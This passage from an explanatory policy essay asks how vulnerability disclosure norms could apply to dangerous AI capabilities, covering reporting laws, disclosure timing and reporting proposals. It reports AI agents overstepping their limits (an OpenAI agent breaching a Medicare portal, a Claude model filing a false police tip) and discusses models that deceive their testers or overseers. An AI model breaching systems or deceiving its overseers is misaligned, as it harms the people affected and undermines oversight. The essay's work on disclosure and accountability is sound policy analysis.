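Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the government is right to decide "who sees what when". His argument is reasonable for a working attack on encryption that billions of people use. It is weaker for research in general, because a pause at three American companies would also stop them from finding the next weakness before somebody else does and from giving CIRG the list of systems that resisted attack. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar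 discoveries.

### How long victims waited to hear of incidents

A lab has less excuse to delay disclosure when its model has already affected someone outside the lab. It can tell the victim privately before a fix is ready without helping attackers.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age (2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The delay was between 63 and 121 days, depending on the exact dates. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable".

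In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) reported that the police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. Anthropic publicly described such cases on 9 October, between 70 and 100 days after the tip.

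The labs only had to send a message, while the PHP developers and nearly 100 vendors had to repair a large part of the web, which took them 71 days.

Each delay has two parts, the time the lab takes to notice what its model did and the time it then takes to tell the victim. The new reporting laws limit only the second part. A lab that tells the victim on day 60 needs better monitoring if it noticed on day 58, but if it noticed on day 2, it withheld the information for eight weeks. The police complaint covers both parts, and the dates alone do not show how long each part took in either case.

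### Legal duties to report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents to the state. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign as a way to comply, sets fixed deadlines for these reports.

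| Rules | Time allowed | Period starts when the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | Determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches; 10 for deaths; 15 for other serious harm | Becomes aware of the model's involvement |

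All of these periods are much shorter than the delays in Australia and Philadelphia, but most of the rules would probably not have applied. California's critical incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and catastrophes, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A breached portal and a false tip are far less serious. New York's lawmakers agreed to follow California's approach closely. The EU's five-day period might cover the Medicare breach if regulators treated an attack on an Australian system as a serious breach under European rules.

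These reports also go to regulators, so a lab could meet its deadline without telling the victim.

None of the three sets a reporting period that begins when a lab discovers a dangerous capability that has harmed nobody. California comes closest by requiring developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The requirement doesn't depend on anyone being hurt, but it applies only once the model has behaved this way.

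Labs instead report capabilities under slower, routine duties. Large developers in California must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, and normally send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from models they use internally. Companies that sign the EU's code give regulators a report on each model by the time it reaches the European market. A lab that discovered abilities like Mythos Preview's the day after filing its quarterly summary could therefore wait about three months before telling California, roughly the same as the 90 days a maintainer gets to fix a flaw.

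## Should vulnerability disclosure norms govern dangerous capabilities?

Some researchers want labs to disclose dangerous capabilities in much the same way as finders disclose software flaws.

The argument by analogy has three premises:

1. Early publication can help attackers more than it helps defenders.
2. Defenders who hear in advance can use the time to prepare.
3. Whoever holds the information has reasons to delay.

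Therefore, labs should privately warn the defenders who need to act, and publish by a fixed date.

OpenAI compared releasing AI models to disclosing software vulnerabilities in 2019, when it called its staged release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure", an older name for coordinated disclosure. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two master's students who rebuilt GPT-2, objected that security researchers often wait only about a month to publish, while OpenAI was waiting several months. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned against assuming that disclosure norms that work for software flaws will also work for AI.

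### Does publication help attackers more?

In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. Defenders gain only if publication leads to an effective defence that people can afford to adopt.

Disclosure suits software flaws because a patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches users over the internet. It is a poor fit for nuclear engineering, because the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse was harder to defend against than software flaws, because it often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, exploiting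 people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which a patch cannot change.

But Shevlane and Dafoe were mostly discussing the publication of research, code and trained models. Announcing that a model can do something gives attackers much less. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) argues that defenders have time to respond if attackers do not know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it. A lab can therefore announce a capability and still leave defenders time to respond, as long as it keeps the model secure. With a software flaw, the vulnerable program is already on users' machines, so knowledge of the flaw is most of what an attacker needs.

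Publishing a method can therefore help attackers more than defenders, but announcing that the capability exists often will not.

### Can defenders use the warning?

A dangerous capability usually has no patch, so defenders have to change whatever it threatens. O'Brien and colleagues suggest, for example, that agencies could use the model to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure, companies that make custom DNA could screen orders better, and computing providers could refuse to host a dangerous model.

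*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that a head start for defenders helps when the capability is finding software flaws. It models a lab that decides how many weeks defenders will have a new model before attackers get it. Defenders must find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Attackers need only find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it is out. Each side tries one step a week, and a step that succeeds with probability *κ* each week takes 1/*κ* weeks on average.

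With Claude Mythos Preview, the estimated weekly probabilities are 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.31 for writing a patch, 0.37 for testing it and 0.26 for building an exploit. Shipping takes one week. A defender therefore needs an average of

1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 10.2 weeks

The same sum gives the following averages for the other cases, excluding exploits built from patches. Anyone without Mythos Preview uses the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

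| Who has Mythos Preview | Patch ships after | Exploit is ready after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Everybody | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Defenders only | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Releasing the AI model to everybody speeds up both attackers and defenders but helps attackers more. Defenders gain an advantage only when they alone have it. In the full model, with two flaws to fix, the best head start for defenders was 24 weeks.

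The direction of this result is more believable than the number. Five simulated experts, all run on the language model GPT-5.1, estimated the probabilities after reading benchmark results and other evidence. The best head start also depends on how much each week of delay costs the lab, and Landolt and colleagues chose that cost from the range in which a limited head start is best. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start falls to 12 weeks. Their analysis also leaves out rival labs. If an open-weight model caught up in four months, the last 48 days of the 168-day head start would protect nobody.

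Project Glasswing provides some evidence. Mosk found that before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' disclosed flaws within a month, and that this share then fell by about 0.9 percentage points relative to the share for Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the drop is not evidence that attacks became rarer. More probably, the partners found and fixed many flaws that attackers had not yet discovered, and publishing them did not set off new attacks.

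However, Glasswing's partners received the model itself and could patch the vulnerabilities it found. The bank executives who only heard about Mythos Preview from US officials could do much less. Glasswing is therefore evidence for giving defenders access, but it provides little evidence about the value of a warning alone, or about capabilities that threaten something harder to repair than software.

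### Who wants to delay, and who wants to announce?

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists reasons for labs to keep quiet: losing commercial secrets, damaging their reputation, facing legal liability and fearing that competitors will not report in return. It adds that a duty to report test results could discourage labs from testing thoroughly.

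AI labs and software companies have similar reasons to delay disclosure, but an outside finder can pressure a software company by threatening to publish. A lab that tests its own unreleased model is both the finder and the maker, so nobody outside the lab knows about the capability or can set a deadline for disclosing it.

Labs can also have an incentive to publicise dangerous capabilities. A company rarely wins customers by announcing a flaw in its product, but a lab may attract customers and investors by announcing that its model is too dangerous to release. The announcement also shows rivals what they could build. A lab might therefore quickly publicise a model's impressive hacking ability while keeping quiet about a model that deceives its testers. The threat of publication would push the lab to address the deception but not the hacking ability, which it already wants to publicise.

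Outsiders, such as hired evaluators or researchers who experiment with a released model, do find some dangerous capabilities, but they often have nowhere suitable to report them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies, and those that mentioned jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) mostly refused reports of them. O'Brien and colleagues warn that finders without a trusted channel may go public, as frustrated finders of software flaws once did.

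Deciding when the disclosure period should start is also harder for a capability than for a flaw. A flaw report has a date, but a capability may improve a little with each version, or appear months after release when somebody connects the model to better tools. People interviewed by O'Brien and colleagues worried that a system built to catch sudden jumps would miss a danger that grew slowly. A lab could avoid some of these problems by choosing a test score in advance and starting the period on the day a model first reaches it.

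### Three replies

#### Publish the existence but not the method

A lab can tell the public what its model can do, how it tested the model and how serious the danger is, without publishing the prompts or tools that produced the result. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a four-level disclosure scale based on this principle and compares it to practice in the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and side effects but not how to synthesise the drug. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also favoured sharing general findings widely and reserving detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies.

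This addresses much of the worry about helping attackers, but even an announcement without details gives them a hint. Chainguard found the PHP flaws in one night with only a hint. Building a model with a new capability usually takes far longer, so the hint is less dangerous in that case. It is more dangerous when the capability has already produced a specific discovery, such as a way to break an encryption method, because others with strong models can look for the same thing.

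#### Treat rivals' progress as rediscovery

A second person may never find a particular software flaw, but a second lab will almost certainly match an AI capability, because the cost of training a model of a given strength keeps falling. Most recent estimates put open-weight models four to ten months behind the leading models.

This gives a way to choose a date. If rivals are *L* days behind and defenders need *P* days to prepare, a warning has to reach defenders within

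*L* − *P*

days of the discovery. If *L* is 120 and *P* is 90, the lab has 30 days to warn them. If defenders need longer than the rivals do, even an immediate warning is too late for some of them, and the lab or the government has to help them prepare faster.

#### Let somebody else hold the deadline

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should require developers to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of AI hardware, and should protect employees who speak out. Otherwise a lab could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

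A government could enforce the deadline, but it may want to use the capability itself. The NSA's role in the recent cryptography cases raised that suspicion. An independent evaluator has less of a conflict of interest, though it needs the lab's permission to test an unreleased model unless the law requires access. An evaluator could confirm the capability, and a separate coordinator could set and publish the deadline so that outsiders could see whether it was met.

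### Four proposals

#### A government clearing house

O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts and designed a system based loosely on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Labs, hired evaluators, government testers and independent researchers would report dangerous capabilities to a coordinator, preferably within the US government. The coordinator would judge how urgent each report was and pass it to the agency responsible for that danger, such as CISA for cyberattacks or the health department for biological weapons. Each agency would lead a standing group of other agencies, companies and outside experts. No agency is clearly responsible for models that act on their own, so the coordinator would take on that responsibility itself.

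A report would contain the test results, the lab's safeguards and the amount of computing power used in training. It would leave out the model's design, training data and training methods, which a thief could use to build a competing model. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that a staff of 15 with a budget of about $8 million a year could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports.

They noticed that nobody had set deadlines for reporting capabilities, and recommended some, citing a US law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a cyber incident. But they proposed no deadline for telling the public, and nothing in their plan would force the coordinator to act on a report. The plan was also meant to strengthen reporting under a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

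#### Reports shared among labs

Kolt and colleagues focus on who should receive which information. Under their proposal, a lab would tell only governments how it trains its models and plans to use them. It would give governments, independent experts and other labs evidence of dangerous capabilities, safety test results, and details of safeguards and incidents, including near misses.

A lab would receive other labs' reports only if it contributed its own. This would give labs an incentive to join that software embargoes don't offer. But a lab that stayed out would receive no warnings and have no duties, even if it was about to release an open-weight model with the same capability.

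Kolt and colleagues also suggest removing a lab's name from reports that go to competitors. This may not do much to hide the lab's identity, because O'Brien and colleagues expected most reports to come from only five to ten companies. A more promising idea is for each lab to pay a deposit on joining and get it back gradually as it reports in good faith. A lab that stayed silent would then lose money even if publicity did not embarrass it. Kolt and colleagues do not specify when labs should report. A lab might report a set number of days before or after release, or when a model crosses a threshold.

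#### Reports from outsiders

The other two proposals are for people outside the labs. In 2025, Longpre and co-authors described AI flaw reporting as fragmented. They favoured defining a flaw broadly, to include any conditions or behaviour that let someone violate a policy on an AI system's safety, security or other harmful effects.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a reporting system around that definition. They first compared 12 existing systems. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. They also found little evidence that labs passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw, so a careful researcher had to fill in a different form for each company.

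Reporters using FLARE-AI first say whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it, then see only the questions that fit their answers. FLARE-AI directs reports about child sexual abuse material elsewhere, because sending the evidence can itself be illegal. Six fields are required. Reporters can then send the same machine-readable report to any number of labs, coordinators and databases, and FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

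This system would help a researcher who found that several released models could do something dangerous, but it also makes it easy to share the details too widely. If a reporter sent them to 30 organisations and each had a 0.5% chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak would be 14%. The system sets no deadline for the recipients, and Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. It also cannot help with models that only the lab can test, where the most dangerous capabilities are likely to appear first.

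### A capability disclosure by date

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a lab discovers that its unreleased model can take control of a water utility's pumps without human help. The model combines known weaknesses in old equipment that can't be replaced quickly. Utilities can protect themselves by disconnecting the equipment from the internet and preparing to run it by hand. There are 1,000 utilities, and specialists can help four a day, so protecting all of them takes 250 days. Rival labs are four to ten months behind.

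The following schedule adapts coordinated disclosure to the case. It assumes a coordinator with legal authority over the lab.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The lab's tests reveal the capability |
| 4 March | The lab tells the coordinator, which announces internally when it will publish |
| 18 March | An outside evaluator confirms the result; equipment makers and cybersecurity agencies get a private warning and supervised use of the model |
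| 31 March | The coordinator tells the public what the model can do and what utilities should do, but not how the attack works |
| 29 June | The lab publishes its test methods and results, without the prompts or attack tools |
| 1 July | Earliest date for a rival model with the same capability |
| 1 January 2028 | Latest date in the expected range |

The 72 hours before the first report match the US rule for cyber incidents. The private warning lasts 13 days, about as long as a linux-distros embargo. It goes only to organisations that can prepare advice or find weaknesses for others, because a warning to all 1,000 utilities would almost certainly leak. If news of the capability leaked earlier, or attackers began to use a similar model, the coordinator would issue the public notice immediately.

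The date of that notice matters a great deal. The table shows how many utilities would be protected by the time a rival model arrived if work began that day.

| Public notice | Rival after 4 months | After 8 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March, day 30 | 368 | 860 | 1,000 |
| 30 May, day 90 | 128 | 620 | 864 |
| None before the rival arrives | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting the standard 90 days instead of 30 would leave 240 more utilities exposed to the fastest rival, and the extra 60 days would not produce a patch.

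An early announcement might also spur rivals to work faster. In this example, four more utilities would be protected for each day earlier the notice came, and four fewer for each day sooner a rival's model arrived. Publishing on day 30 instead of day 90 would therefore be a mistake only if it sped up the rival by more than 60 days. That seems unlikely for a notice that reveals no method, though it could happen if the capability surprised everyone and was easy to copy.

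Even the early notice leaves 632 utilities exposed if the rival takes four months. Doubling the number of specialists would reduce that to 264. When a capability has no patch, money and skilled help for defenders may matter more than the timing of the notice.

#### Other dangers need different schedules

A longer silence would be reasonable if the model could design dangerous viruses whose genetic sequences got past current screening. Companies that make DNA to order could improve their screening after a private warning, while the public could do very little with the news. O'Brien and colleagues work through a similar example, in which others build a comparable tool within 6 to 12 months. The silence should still end on a fixed date, before rivals are likely to catch up.

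If the model could imitate anyone's voice, nearly everyone would need to change how they check a caller's identity. The lab would have no small group to warn first, so it should announce the capability at once.

If a model the lab used internally had learned to deceive its overseers, the lab would have to do most of the work of fixing it. Regulators would still need to know about the deception to judge whether the lab should keep using the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that labs disclose the capabilities of the models they use internally, how they use them, their safety measures and who oversees them.

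### Which norms carry over?

| Norm for software flaws | For dangerous capabilities | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tell those who can act first, in private | Carries over | A few organisations can often prepare defences for many others |
| Publish early if the secret is out | Carries over | Silence then protects nobody |
| Give the recipient proof | Needs changing | Outsiders cannot check a claim about a model they cannot use, so an evaluator needs access |
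| Set a fixed deadline | Needs changing | An outside body should set it, counting from the discovery and allowing for rivals' progress |
| Keep an embargo among everyone who must act | Needs changing | It can work for DNA companies but not for 1,000 utilities |
| Publish full technical details at the end | Fails in most cases | There may never be a fix that makes the method safe to publish |
| Rely on the finder's threat to publish | Fails when the lab is the finder | The lab cannot credibly threaten itself and may welcome the publicity |

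A coordinator would therefore need some other penalty for a lab that reported late. It could keep part of the deposit that Kolt and colleagues suggest, impose a fine, or delay the model's release. A delay would probably be the most effective penalty for a lab racing its competitors, but it would also give the lab a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities just before a launch, so the law would have to require testing as well as reporting. The law could also protect labs that report promptly from some legal liability, as both Kolt and colleagues and the participants in the risk-modelling workshop suggest.
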